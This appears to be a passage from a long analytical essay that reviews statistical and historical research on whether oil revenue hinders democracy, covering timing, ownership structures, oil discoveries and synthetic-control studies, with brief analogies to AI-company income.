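Andersen and Ross compared how often countries became democracies before and after 1980, using two thresholds for counting a country as an oil producer.

| Oil income per head | Yearly chance of a democratic transition, 1940–1980 | Yearly chance, 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
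| Above $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Below $500 | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Above $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to how often autocracies became democracies. Afterwards, those below the 100-dollar threshold became democracies at more than twice the rate of those above it, and at nearly five times the rate when the higher threshold was used. Over the 22 years from 1981 to 2002, an autocracy with a 3.70% chance each year of becoming a democracy would have had a 56% chance of doing so at some point, compared with 29% for one with a yearly chance of 1.56%.

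Between the two periods, the rate of democratisation hardly changed among producers above 100 dollars but rose among other countries. This fits the idea that oil protected autocrats from a worldwide wave of democratisation, but the rates alone cannot rule out that the wave simply reached parts of the world with less oil.

Countries also enter and leave the group of producers as they find oil or prices change, which could distort the comparison. Andersen and Ross therefore followed eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960, including the United States, Canada, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and compared them with 107 others. The two groups still diverged from the late 1970s onward.

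### How large the effect is, and when it begins

To test the change more strictly, Andersen and Ross kept Haber and Menaldo's data and control variables, including the fixed effects, but allowed oil's effect to differ before and after a chosen year. In their preferred version, they also allowed five years instead of one for oil income to affect democracy, because institutions change slowly and many oil states keep savings funds that protect their budgets from a sudden fall in revenue.

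They measured the effect of a rise of $2,618 in oil income per head. This is one standard deviation, which is commonly used to represent a large but not extreme difference. The table shows the effect of a rise of this size, based on their estimates for eight possible breaks.

| Last year before the break | Change in democracy score over five years, on a 100-point scale | Statistically significant? |
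|---|---|---|
| 1976 | +0.2 | No |
| 1978 | +0.1 | No |
| 1980 | −1.0 | No |
| 1982 | −3.3 | Yes |
| 1984 | −4.7 | Yes |
| 1986 | −4.2 | Yes |
| 1988 | −3.3 | Yes |
| 1990 | −2.7 | Yes |

The margins of error are wide. The data are compatible with a range from a fall of about 2.5 points to a rise of 0.4 with a break in 1980, and with a fall of about 2 to 7 points with a break in 1984.

Andersen and Ross give smaller figures for the long run, a fall of 0.6 points with the 1980 break and 2.9 points with the 1984 break. These figures are hard to reconcile with their model, in which about 60% of a country's score carries over from five years earlier. If oil income stays high, each new fall should add to what remains of the earlier ones, so the total should approach about 2.5 times the five-year effect.

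By another measure, oil matters very little, explaining at most 0.34% of the variation in democracy within countries since 1945. Andersen and Ross reply that most of this variation occurred in countries without much oil, or before oil began to have an effect. They estimate that oil explains about 4.5% of the variation within autocratic oil producers after 1984. Even by that estimate, other factors must account for most of the change in how democratic a particular oil state is from one year to the next.

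Oil's average effect can be small even if it has a large effect on a few countries. Suppose that becoming a democracy raises a country's score by 50 points and nothing else changes it. At the yearly rates for 1981 to 2002, about 17% of autocracies without oil would become democracies within five years, compared with about 8% of those with oil. The oil countries' average score would then be only about 5 points lower than the others', even though oil had more than halved the rate of transition.

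### Is the break a weakness?

The same data can give an effect of 1 point or nearly 5, depending on which year the researcher chooses for the break, and Andersen and Ross concede that 1980 might seem arbitrary. But every break they tried from 1982 to 1990 gave a clearly negative effect, which answers much of this concern. They also ran a version with no break, in which the effect of oil could change gradually over time, and it turned from positive to negative between 1975 and 1985.

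These tests support a change in the relationship around 1980, but they don't show what caused it. Andersen and Ross attribute it to the nationalisations of the 1970s, which gave governments control of the oil money, though they acknowledge they cannot prove this. The nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976, whereas the estimated effect is largest when the break is set at 1984. Andersen and Ross expect some delay, because governments often took five or ten years to gain full control of the oil money.

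Another possible explanation is that few autocracies of any kind became democracies between 1940 and 1980, so there were few transitions for oil to prevent. Oil money may have been able to protect a dictator in 1960, but most dictators did not need the protection then. Under this explanation, the effect of oil depends on how much pressure for democracy a ruler faces, whereas under Andersen and Ross's it depends on whether he controls the oil money. Both conditions changed within about a decade of each other, so worldwide data alone can hardly separate their effects.

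In some of their models, Andersen and Ross find that oil income before the break was still associated with slightly more democracy. They doubt that oil caused this, partly because rich democracies invest more in extracting it.

### Countries that drop out of the data

Lall offers a different reason why Ross and his critics reached opposite conclusions. In most of these studies, the researcher discards a country's record for any year in which even one variable is missing. Autocracies publish less information than democracies, so the remaining records contain too many democracies.

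Missing data affected the two sides of the dispute in opposite ways. Ross's 2001 dataset covered 157 countries, but gaps excluded more than 40 of them from the analysis, leaving too few autocracies with little or no oil, which are the cases that count against a curse. Haber and Menaldo's large test lost two-thirds of its eligible records. The lost records included data on 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never democratised. Those countries are the most likely to show a curse if there is one.

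Lall filled the gaps with a method called multiple imputation. A computer program predicts each missing value from the recorded data many times, adding random variation to reflect the prediction's uncertainty. The researcher then repeats the analysis on each completed dataset and averages the results. If the predictions differ widely, the margin of error grows.

With the gaps filled, the effect Ross found in 2001 shrank to less than a quarter of its size, and it was no longer statistically significant in the versions with regional controls. Haber and Menaldo's small positive effect turned negative but was not significant. The shift Andersen and Ross found after 1980, by contrast, grew by more than a third and remained significant. Lall concludes that the curse has existed only since the nationalisations.

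This supports Andersen and Ross but is not independent confirmation, because it uses the same model and starts from the same data. Multiple imputation also works well only if the recorded data are a good guide to the missing values. A dictatorship may hide its budget because the figures are unusual, in which case they can't be predicted from other countries' budgets. Figures for fiscal reliance exist for only 18 countries, so the program had to predict nearly all the values, and Lall gives those results less weight.

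### A different pattern in Latin America

Even if oil has had a negative effect on average since 1980, its effect may not be the same everywhere. In his 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, Ross analysed democratic transitions since 1960 and allowed oil's effect to differ in Latin America. In Lall's replication, ten times as much oil income per head roughly halved the odds of a transition outside Latin America but more than doubled them within it. This fits Dunning's argument that oil can reassure the rich in very unequal countries, but inequality may not be the reason for the regional difference.

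Smith and Waldner go further and argue that the harmful effect may be confined to some regions. Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's comparison of oil producers with other countries in the same region, using four versions of the test. In all four, the relationship between oil and democracy shifted in a negative direction after 1980, and the shift was statistically significant in three. Differences in average democracy between regions therefore cannot explain the entire result. But this comparison does not refute Smith and Waldner, because the average across all regions can be negative even if oil does harm in only one or two of them.

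### Autocracies and democracies respond differently

Most of the estimates so far do not distinguish blocked transitions to democracy from democratic breakdowns, since either could lower the average democracy score. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) separated them, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006.

They classified every country in every year as either an autocracy or a democracy, and observed 121 changes to democracy and 72 changes to autocracy. They avoided a graded score because oil may prevent a change to democracy without making a country more autocratic. A dictatorship that would have become a democracy without oil stays at the same score, so a study that looks for falling scores will miss this effect.

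Wiens and colleagues measured resource dependence by the value of oil and other minerals produced, as a share of GDP. They would have preferred to measure fiscal reliance, which is closer to the revenue claim, but too few countries had the data. Andersen and Ross object to measures of dependence because these exaggerate resource wealth in poor countries. If a dictator ruins his country's farms and factories, oil's share of GDP rises even if oil production doesn't. Wiens and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for income and growth.

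Their model estimates the odds that a country will be a democracy in a given year, depending on what it was the year before. If r is the share of resources in GDP, the part of the equation that concerns resources is

log odds of democracy = −5.13r, if the country was an autocracy the year before;

log odds of democracy = (−5.13 + 4.88)r = −0.25r, if it was already a democracy.

The second line nearly cancels the first. If an autocracy has a 5% chance of becoming a democracy next year, a rise in resources from 5% to 10% of its GDP lowers that chance to 3.8%. A rise from 25% to 50% cuts the chance by 72%. But if a democracy has a 98% chance of surviving the year, a rise from 5% to 10% lowers that chance by only about 0.02 percentage points. Wiens and colleagues conclude that resource dependence makes autocracies less likely to democratise and has no appreciable effect on whether democracies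 survive. The finding about democracies is the most relevant statistical result for people who live in one and worry about AI income.

Wiens and colleagues also report much larger effects over the long run. They calculate that a lasting rise in resources from 5% to 5.5% of GDP lowers an autocracy's chance of being democratic ten years later by 14%. These long-run figures are much less reliable than the one-year effects. The calculation treats 0.88, the model's coefficient for having been a democracy the year before, as the share of the effect that carries over from each year to the next. In the version of the model that uses oil alone, this coefficient is 2.13, and the same formula would make the effect of oil grow without limit.

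### How far the result for democracies can be trusted

Wiens and colleagues used random effects rather than country fixed effects. In their type of model, fixed effects discard every country that never switches between autocracy and democracy, which would have removed 83 of the 166 countries: 58 that were always autocracies and 25 that were always democracies. Losing so many stable autocracies would have hidden the pattern they wanted to test. Random effects keep these countries but assume that a country's unmeasured lasting features are unrelated to its resource dependence, which is close to the assumption that made Ross's original comparison doubtful. A statistical check found no sign that this assumption had distorted their results, but such a check can miss a real problem.

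The result is also weak evidence about democracies that depend heavily on resources, because there were hardly any. When Wiens and colleagues grouped countries by their average dependence, every country with an average above 25% of GDP was an autocracy. Norway was in their low group, where the average was between 3% and 8%. The equation can produce an estimate for a democracy that gets a third of its income from oil, but only by extrapolating from very different countries.

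Like Haber and Menaldo, Wiens and colleagues assumed that oil's effect stayed constant over a very long period. If oil became dangerous to democracies only after 1980, their average could hide that change.

Some evidence suggests that democracies with more oil income per head are more likely to break down. Ross's estimates in *The Oil Curse* imply that ten times as much oil income goes with odds of breakdown about a third higher from 1960 to 2006, and about 75% higher from 1980 onwards. From 1960 to 1979 the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Ross was missing little data, and his results barely changed when Lall filled the gaps. Ross explains the breakdowns by arguing that oil helps whoever is in office. In an autocracy this preserves the regime, but elected leaders can use low taxes and generous spending to win support while they dismantle the limits on their power.

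In 2009 the political scientist Kevin Morrison had argued, to the contrary, that non-tax revenue makes both autocracies and democracies more stable, because governments can use it to satisfy the groups that threaten them. His analysis left out 79% of the eligible records because they had missing data. Lall filled in the missing data, examined the two kinds of regime separately, and found that revenue from state-owned enterprises, which includes most governments' oil money, still made autocracies more stable. This revenue now appeared to make democracies less stable, but the evidence was weak, and non-tax revenue as a whole had no clear effect on democracies.

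Oil can also keep one dictator from losing power to another. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1945 and 2010 and found that a regime became less likely to give way to a new autocracy as its own country's oil income rose. Their evidence that oil prevents democratisation came only from differences between countries, so it was open to Haber and Menaldo's objection. Lall reports that filling the gaps in their data made their findings agree with the rest of his results.

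The evidence is thus stronger for autocracies than for democracies, and weakest for rich democracies. Ross split his democracies at an income of 5,000 dollars per head. The estimated effect of oil on breakdowns was about the same size in both groups, but it was only weakly significant statistically among the poorer countries and not significant among the richer ones. Among the richer countries, the margin of error is wide enough that ten times as much oil income could go with odds of breakdown anywhere from about 40% lower to about three times as high. Rich democracies break down too rarely for the data to show whether wealth protects a democracy from oil.

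## Historical comparisons of who owned and taxed the oil

The revenue claim is about the money a government receives, but most statistical studies measure how much oil a country produces. Until the 1970s, foreign companies pumped and sold the oil of most poor countries and kept much of the profit, so a country could produce a lot of oil while its government received little of the money. This may explain why oil seems to have held back democracy only since about 1980.

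### How governments gained control of the rents

Under the concession system, a government gave a company the sole right to find and sell oil, often across much of the country and for several decades. In return, the government received a royalty or a share of the profits. Seven Western companies, the "Seven Sisters", dominated the trade, including the forerunners of Exxon, Chevron and BP. Andersen and Ross describe how these companies kept most of the rent. Their contracts were very favourable, and they controlled the shipping and marketing as well as the wells. A subsidiary could sell crude cheaply to another branch of the same company, so that the profit appeared outside the producing country. The companies also colluded to control world supply, which left a dissatisfied government with few other buyers.

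The companies even set the "posted price", the official price used to calculate what they owed the governments, and they cut it without warning in 1959 and 1960. According to the historian Clark, the resulting uproar guaranteed that producing countries would demand more. Five exporting countries founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960. Over the next decade, newer producers such as Libya and Algeria joined the older ones in challenging the concessions.

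Governments gained further leverage as demand for oil outgrew new discoveries. They renegotiated contracts, reduced concession areas and, increasingly, seized the companies' assets. These nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. Qatar and Ecuador set up new state companies to manage the seized assets, while Iraq used an existing one. Even governments that were reluctant to expropriate got better terms, because the companies feared losing everything. By 1980, according to *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s*, national oil companies produced and marketed well over half the crude for sale on world markets.

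Andersen and Ross cite an estimate by Bernard Mommer that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Prices also rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, so governments received a larger share of a much larger profit.

### Why a curse might appear only afterwards

To separate the two changes, suppose a barrel costs 1 dollar to produce and sells for 3 dollars at first and 12 dollars later. These prices are invented.

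| | Rent per barrel | Government's share | Government's income per barrel | Government's income per dollar of oil sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $2 | 50% | $1.00 | 33 cents |
| Only the price rises | $11 | 50% | $5.50 | 46 cents |
| Only the share rises | $2 | 98% | $1.96 | 65 cents |
| Both rise | $11 | 98% | $10.78 | 90 cents |

The higher price accounts for most of the extra money per barrel. But Andersen and Ross measure oil income by the value of production, so their figures already include the price rise. Their figures don't measure how much of each dollar of oil reaches the government, which in the example increases more because of the larger share than because of the higher price. A researcher using this measure would record two countries with equal oil sales as equally oil-rich, even if one ruler received almost three times as much money as the other.

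This could explain why oil's effect became stronger, but not why oil had hardly any effect before, since governments already received half the profits in the early 1960s. If harm were proportional to the money that reached the ruler, each dollar of oil in the example would have done a little over a third as much harm before the change as after it. The estimates for the earlier period show no harm, although an effect that size would be hard to detect when so few countries produced much oil.

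Andersen and Ross suggest that autocratic oil governments crossed a threshold in the mid to late 1970s, when they became rich enough to withstand the wave of democratisation that followed. They could not prove this because they lacked reliable data on nationalisation. Such data would allow a stricter test because countries took control of their oil at different times. Mexico nationalised its oil in 1938, and Saudi Arabia completed its takeover in 1980. If oil's political effect depends on who controls the money, it should begin earlier in the countries that took control earlier. Andersen and Ross chose not to run this test because the transfer was so gradual that it is hard to date for each country.

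### Four kinds of ownership

Jones Luong and Weinthal, in *Oil is Not a Curse* (2010), argue that the harm comes from the ownership structure countries choose for their oil industry, not from the oil itself. They distinguish four kinds of ownership and compare five former Soviet countries, which all inherited Soviet institutions but chose different owners for their oil and gas after 1991.

| Kind of ownership | Who owns and runs the industry | Example |
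|---|---|---|
| State ownership with control | The state owns the industry and runs it. | Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |
| State ownership without control | The state owns the industry, but foreign companies do much of the work and have a say in how it is run. | Azerbaijan |
| Private domestic ownership | The country's own citizens own the companies. | Russia |
| Private foreign ownership | Foreign companies hold the majority of the rights. | Kazakhstan |

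Jones Luong and Weinthal seek to explain the fiscal regime, the rules by which a government taxes and spends. A strong regime limits what the government can take and how it can spend the money, while a weak one leaves both to the ruler's discretion. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of making and enforcing agreements, what the public expects, and the balance of power among those who claim the money.

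When the state owns and runs the oil industry, the officials who spend the money also control the company that earns it. They can move funds between the company and the treasury without written rules, and no outside owner can insist on any. The public expects a share of the oil wealth, so the government spends freely and taxes lightly.

Private domestic owners are separate from the government and have their own money to protect. The government has trouble planning its budget because it cannot easily find out what they earn. The owners cannot be sure what the government will demand next year, so they have trouble planning their investments. Both sides therefore have a reason to negotiate a stable tax law. Jones Luong and Weinthal interpret Russia's tax reforms after the financial crisis of August 1998 as a bargain of this kind.

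Foreign owners can also bargain over tax, but they have less reason to care how the government spends the proceeds. Their position weakens over time, a process known as the obsolescing bargain. A company that hasn't yet invested can stay away, but once it has paid for wells and pipelines, it can't take them with it, so the government can demand better terms.

Weinthal and Jones Luong had proposed private domestic ownership of oil on these grounds in a 2006 article. They wrote that in some countries it would constrain leaders better than the usual remedies, although advisers rarely suggest it.

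The history of oil ownership supports part of Andersen and Ross's explanation but complicates the timing. *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, a concluding book chapter, reports that more than three-quarters of petroleum sectors in the developing world were state-owned less than a decade after the wave of nationalisation began in the early 1960s. That was several years before expropriations peaked and about a decade before oil's effect on democracy appears in the data. The timing may differ because the chapter counts countries, including minor producers, while the expropriation data count seizures of company assets. Legal ownership is also a poor guide to how much money a ruler received, because a government could own its oil and still receive only half the profit.

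### What the five countries can show

The Soviet comparison is weak evidence about private domestic ownership because Russia is the only example of it. Russia also differed from the other four countries in ways that could have produced a stronger fiscal regime even without private oil companies. It had a much larger non-oil economy, and in the 1990s it held competitive elections and had a parliament that could block the government's tax bills.

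Examples from elsewhere are also scarce, because only a handful of developing countries adopted private domestic ownership in the twentieth century. The United States has a long history of it, but Karl (2007) objects to treating the country as a successful oil state, because it never depended mainly on oil export rents. American democracy was also much older than the oil industry.

The comparison may show that ownership affects how a government taxes and spends, but it provides no example of private ownership producing or preserving a democracy. The four countries other than Russia remained autocracies under three different kinds of ownership, and Russia became more autocratic in the 2000s.

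### Russia and the fall of Yukos

For a few years, Russia's oil produced large rents, most of which did not reach the government. *Ambivalence of Power in the Twenty-First-Century Economy* puts Russia's total resource rent in 2000 at 21.69% of GDP and the government's resource revenue at 5.12%, so the state captured about 24% of the rent. A study that measured only oil production would have classed Russia as a major oil state even though its government received so little of the rent.

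The arrangement did not last. The government had sold most of the industry in the 1990s, and Yukos became one of the largest private oil companies. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the tax authorities claimed billions of dollars from Yukos. *Resource revanchism* recounts how the company's most valuable assets passed to Rosneft, the state oil company. The government destroyed Yukos largely through tax demands, which counts against the argument that private owners make a government negotiate its taxes.

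Wilson Center's *Wheel of Fortune*, a summary of a talk by Thane Gustafson about his book on Russian oil, reports his argument that privatisation made the owners of Russia's oil companies very rich but did not guarantee their freedom from government control. According to a review of the book in Quartz, the state had kept legal rights over field development, pipelines, exploration licences and domestic distribution. A company that needs a licence to drill and a state pipeline to export cannot easily defy the government.

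Private ownership may even have helped the state recover its power. Gustafson argues that the private companies' success sharply raised tax revenue, which helped rebuild the central government. Oil prices also surged after 1998, while Vladimir Putin recentralised power. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes that the Kremlin reasserted its control over national television during this period. Because these events happened together, it is hard to tell how much of Putin's power came from oil money and how much from his control of the police, courts and media.

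Jones Luong and Weinthal could reply that the takeover fits their theory. The government had reason to attack Yukos because an independent owner could resist it, and taking the company removed that constraint. This is plausible, but it shows a weakness of private ownership as a remedy. Owners can make a government bargain only if courts or other institutions prevent it from seizing their property, and countries where rulers have few limits on their power usually lack such institutions.

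### Why rulers nationalise

In Russia, the ruler's political position helped determine who owned the oil. Mahdavi (2020), in *Power Grab*, argues that this is generally true and that leaders nationalise to stay in office. He distinguishes taking legal ownership while private companies still run the oil fields from creating a state company to run them. A ruler who controls operations can raise production quickly and spend the money on political support. The harm comes later, when the state company has invested too little in new fields and equipment.

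Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state company would bring in 100 a year for three years and then 50 a year, while private companies would pay a steady 70. An insecure ruler who expects to last three years does better by nationalising, which brings in 300 rather than 210. A secure ruler who expects to last fifteen years does better by leaving the private companies in place, which brings in 1,050 rather than 900.

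Mahdavi adds that rulers usually act after learning that another country has a better deal. He tested the theory using data on national oil companies worldwide and structured interviews with oil experts. The results supported both parts of his explanation, that rulers respond to what they learn about other countries' contracts and to how secure they think they are. He also compares Iran with Saudi Arabia, which both learned about better terms elsewhere in the late 1940s. The strong Saudi monarchy left its oil in private hands in 1949, whereas the weaker Iranian regime nationalised in 1951.

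The companies' behaviour could explain the same pattern. In *Nationalizing Natural Resources*, a roundtable on Mahdavi's book, Bauerle Danzman, Weinthal and colleagues (2021) point out that a company has good reason to concede to a ruler who will be in power for decades but may hold out against one who could soon be gone. Weak rulers might therefore nationalise because the company refuses to negotiate, not because they prefer to run the industry. The Saudi and Iranian histories fit this explanation equally well. The companies agreed in 1950 to give Saudi Arabia half the profits, while Iran nationalised after failing to get better terms from the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) is also consistent with it. That study examined 65 producing countries between 1945 and 2005 and found that nationalisation was less likely when companies themselves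 renegotiated the contracts.

Mahdavi argues that nationalisation helps weak rulers survive because it gives them more oil revenue. In a comment on the book, Pauline Jones (formerly Jones Luong) points out the paradox that weak leaders nationalise and grow stronger, while strong leaders who decline to do so limit their own access to the money. Iran shows how hard Mahdavi's argument is to test, because whether nationalisation prolonged the leader's rule there depends on who counts as the leader. Mohammad Mosaddegh, who led the campaign for nationalisation and became prime minister in 1951, lost office two years later in a coup backed by Britain and the United States. The Shah stayed on his throne until 1979.

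### Does ownership shape politics, or politics ownership?

If state-owned oil industries are more common under unaccountable rulers, state ownership may result from weak accountability rather than cause it. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, found that between 1960 and 2006 governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. A researcher who compared countries after they had nationalised would therefore find weak institutions even if state ownership had done nothing to weaken them.

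Jones Luong and Weinthal also think politics influences ownership, but they disagree with Mahdavi about how. According to the roundtable, they expect strong rulers to take control because these rulers have other revenue and face little opposition, and so can bear the risks. If they are right, state ownership is most common where rulers already faced few challenges, and a simple comparison would attribute some existing autocracy to ownership. If Mahdavi is right, the rulers who nationalise are the ones most likely to fall, so the comparison would understate how much the money helps them stay in power. High prices distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because they encourage nationalisation and also enrich rulers who already receive a share of the profits, some of whom would have stayed in power without nationalising.

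The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s reduces the problem somewhat. Governments in very different political situations took control of their oil within a few years of each other, partly because the world market had changed and they could see what other exporters were getting, so domestic politics cannot fully explain the takeovers. But nearly every oil exporter in the developing world took part, which leaves few similar countries to show what would have happened under private ownership.

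### Rent that reaches the ruler

Oil rent seems to be politically dangerous only when it reaches the ruler and few people can refuse it to him. A parliament could refuse it by rejecting the budget, a court by blocking a seizure, or an owner by successfully resisting a tax. Under the old concessions, much of the rent never reached the government. Norway's government collects most of the rent from its oil, but parliament and voters decide how to use it. In Russia, private owners could withhold some of the rent until the state broke the largest of them.

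There is moderately good evidence that oil's effect on democracy depends on governments capturing the profits. Governments' share of the profits rose sharply before the effect became visible, and theories of rentier states assume that the money reaches the government. But nobody has shown, country by country, that the effect begins when the government takes control. There is less direct evidence for the importance of people who can refuse, and it comes from only a few countries. Their importance would fit the finding that resource dependence prolongs autocracies without appreciably endangering democracies, but other differences between autocracies and democracies could also explain that finding.

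Private ownership therefore keeps income out of a ruler's control only while the owners can resist taxation or takeover, and the same would be true of AI companies.

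## Studies of oil discoveries, price changes and falling production

Politics influences both who owns a country's oil and how much the country produces. Governments decide where companies may drill and on what terms, and companies decide whether they trust a government enough to invest. Where autocracy and oil income occur together, the autocracy may therefore have led to the oil income. Economists call this reverse causation, and according to Andersen and Ross it was one of the faults that Haber and Menaldo found in earlier studies. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying changes in oil income that rulers did not choose, such as a large discovery, a jump in the world price or the decline of ageing fields.

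### How politics affects oil production

Some of the best evidence that politics affects production comes from national borders. Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, cites research by Cust and Harding on places where oil might lie on both sides of a border. Companies did 95% more exploratory drilling in the country with the better institutions, although the geology was presumably similar on both sides. Metcalf and Wolfram, in *Cursed Resources*, found that oil production fluctuates less in democracies than in autocracies, and that a country's political openness affects how much it produces relative to its reserves.

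If companies prefer well-governed countries, a simple comparison makes oil look less harmful than it is, because some countries have oil income partly thanks to their good institutions. *The Institutions Curse* (Menaldo 2016) argues that weak states turn to oil because they cannot tax, which would make oil look more harmful than it is.

Suppose two countries have the same geology. One government can collect 30 in tax, and the other, which has few competent officials, can collect only 10. Opening a new region to oil companies would bring either government 5. That adds a sixth to the first government's revenue and a half to the second's, so the second has much more reason to offer the companies whatever terms they want. Decades later, the second country produces more oil. If governments with few competent officials also tend to be autocratic, a researcher will find that countries with more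 oil are more autocratic, even though the oil didn't make them so.

Both biases could operate at once, since one depends on how badly rulers want oil money and the other on how willing companies are to invest. Country fixed effects would not remove the first bias if a sudden budget crisis led a ruler to seek oil revenue and silence his critics in the same few years.

Brooks and Kurtz (2016), in *Oil and Democracy*, trace both oil income and democracy to industrialisation, especially when the government directs it. They analysed worldwide data from 1970 to 2006 and the history of industry in Latin America. After accounting for how oil income depends on development and how regimes tend to spread between neighbouring countries, they concluded that oil is not necessarily a curse and may even help democracy.

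Their argument does not by itself show that oil is harmless to democracy. An industrialising country can find and extract more oil, and it also has more of the urban workers and professionals who often press for democracy. If industrialisation causes both, a simple comparison should make oil look better for democracy than it is. The spread of regimes between neighbours challenges the political resource curse more directly, because many large producers are neighbours in one largely autocratic region.

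### Large discoveries and the rocks beneath them

Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, used the timing and size of oil discoveries instead of production, because a ruler can order more drilling but cannot decide how much oil there is to find. Most of a country's big discoveries usually fall within a few years, which Tsui calls its peak discovery period. He compared how democracy developed before and after this period in countries that had found different amounts of oil.

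Tsui estimated that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, pushed a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades. His summary for VoxEU gives a figure of about 15 points for countries that were not democracies, which is about the difference between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. The estimate nearly doubled when he accounted for oil quality, field depth and other influences on extraction costs. One would expect this if rent does the harm, because cheap, high-quality oil yields more rent per barrel. Discoveries had essentially no effect in countries that were already democracies.

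Very few countries have found 100 billion barrels. If the effect is proportional to the size of the discovery, a country that finds 10 billion loses only 1.5 to 2 points. Tsui's estimates also became less precise when he divided the oil by the number of inhabitants. This counts against the idea that rulers use oil to buy off their citizens or spare them taxes, since the same field provides much less money per person in a country of 100 million people than in a country of one million. Tsui suggests that politicians may care about the total value of the oil. This fits the argument that rulers fight harder to keep power because oil makes it more valuable. In related work with Anca Cotet, he found that oil-rich autocracies had no more civil wars than others but spent significantly more on their armed forces.

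Exploration still influences Tsui's measure, because oil can't be discovered where nobody drills. Cassidy instead used sedimentary basins, areas where the earth's crust has sunk and filled with sediment, and where heat and pressure over millions of years may have turned buried organic matter into oil. No government can change how many basins lie beneath its territory. Cassidy predicted each country's oil production between 1966 and 2008 from the area and type of its basins, then tested whether countries with more predicted oil were less democratic.

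Countries whose geology favoured oil were less democratic, had more corruption and collected less tax as a share of GDP, although oil raised their GDP per head. In several versions of the analysis, an ordinary comparison that ignored reverse causation found much less harm. This is the opposite of what Menaldo's argument implies, and it suggests that well-governed countries tend to produce more oil than their geology would predict. The harm to democracy and taxation was concentrated in countries where few institutions limited the ruler's decisions between 1950 and 1965, before most of the oil production Cassidy studied.

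Geology is an imperfect test because countries with more basins may also differ in religion and history. Cassidy checked nine older characteristics of countries and found that one, the Muslim share of the population in 1950, was strongly related to the basins. Controlling for it reduced the estimated harm to institutions but did not eliminate it. Reassuringly, countries with more basins were no less democratic before the world produced much oil.

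Discoveries can damage democracy while people's lives improve. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that were not resource-rich until they made major discoveries after 1950. Their GDP per head rose and stayed higher, education improved and infant mortality fell, but their democratic institutions weakened.

### Twelve countries and their synthetic controls

Tsui's averages could hide large differences between countries, so Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, estimated the effect separately for each country. They used synthetic control, a method that weights countries without an oil discovery so that their average closely matches the studied country before its discovery. The weighted average then serves as an estimate of how that country would have developed without the discovery.

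Synthetic Cameroon, for example, is about 37% Nepal, 30% Paraguay and 16% Tanzania, with smaller shares of Benin, Uruguay and Niger. In the ten years before Cameroon's discoveries peaked in 1977, the real and synthetic countries had almost the same democracy score. To judge whether a later gap could be due to chance, Masi and Ricciuti pretended that each comparison country had experienced the same event in the same year, and measured the gaps that resulted. They took a real gap seriously only if it was larger than most of these.

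The study started with 15 developing countries whose oil discoveries peaked in the 1970s or later, and dropped Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand because the program could not match them well. The table shows the average Polity score of the other twelve from the 16th to the 20th year after the peak, on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Country | Actual score | Synthetic score | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
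| Viet Nam | −7.0 | 5.1 | Significantly less democratic |
| Sudan | −7.0 | 4.1 | Significantly less democratic |
| Cameroon | −4.0 | 4.6 | Significantly less democratic |
| Republic of Congo | −4.6 | 0.5 | Significantly less democratic |
| Chad | −3.2 | 1.4 | Significantly less democratic |
| Kazakhstan (years 11 to 15) | −6.0 | −3.0 | Significantly less democratic |
| Mexico | 3.6 | 6.2 | Significant for only three years after the peak |
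| Tunisia | −5.0 | −3.3 | Not significant |
| Colombia | 7.0 | 9.3 | Not significant |
| India | 8.0 | 9.7 | Not significant |
| Brazil | 8.0 | 8.1 | Significant for only the first ten years |
| Gabon | −4.0 | −7.9 | More democratic, probably for other reasons |

Masi and Ricciuti attribute Gabon's result to the strikes and violent demonstrations of 1990, which led to multiparty elections. They conclude that oil strengthened existing autocracies and did not harm established democracies.

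The second half of that conclusion, which Drago and Laine cite as a possible escape from the intelligence curse, is based on India and Colombia. Both scored lower than their synthetic versions, but by too little to rule out chance. Neither country depended much on resources. In the years before the peak, rents from all natural resources came to 2.3% of GDP in India and 6.6% in Colombia, compared with about 40% in the Republic of Congo. These cases therefore cannot show how a democracy would cope if most of its revenue came from rents.

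The results for autocracies also vary in quality. Portugal, which makes up 83% of synthetic Brazil, became a democracy just after Brazil's discoveries peaked in 1975. Brazil's apparent loss therefore largely reflects Portugal's revolution, and when Masi and Ricciuti left Portugal out, the estimated effect on Brazil turned positive. Bulgaria makes up over a third of synthetic Viet Nam. Its communist government fell when Soviet control of eastern Europe ended, whereas Viet Nam's survived, and oil is not the obvious reason for that difference. Sudan began exporting oil only in 1999 and Chad only in 2003, well after each had fallen behind its synthetic version. Oil revenue cannot have caused those gaps, although the expectation of it might have contributed.

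Masi and Ricciuti's explanation depends on expectations. They interpret the peak as a sign that oil will become scarcer, which gives rulers a reason to shut rivals out and keep what remains for themselves. Tsui instead treats the same event as a gain in wealth. Masi and Ricciuti could test the effect of the first giant discovery, rather than the peak, in only six countries. They found little sign that democracy suffered from that point. In India and Viet Nam, the synthetic version became more democratic than the real country only after the later peak.

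### When the world price changes

Most governments cannot control the world price of oil, so a price rise gives an exporter extra income that its own politics did not create. The jump in prices after the 1973 oil embargo made several countries with undeveloped oil industries dependent on resource income. In *Refining the Oil Curse*, Liou and Musgrave (2014) built a synthetic control for each of these countries to estimate how it would have developed without the money.

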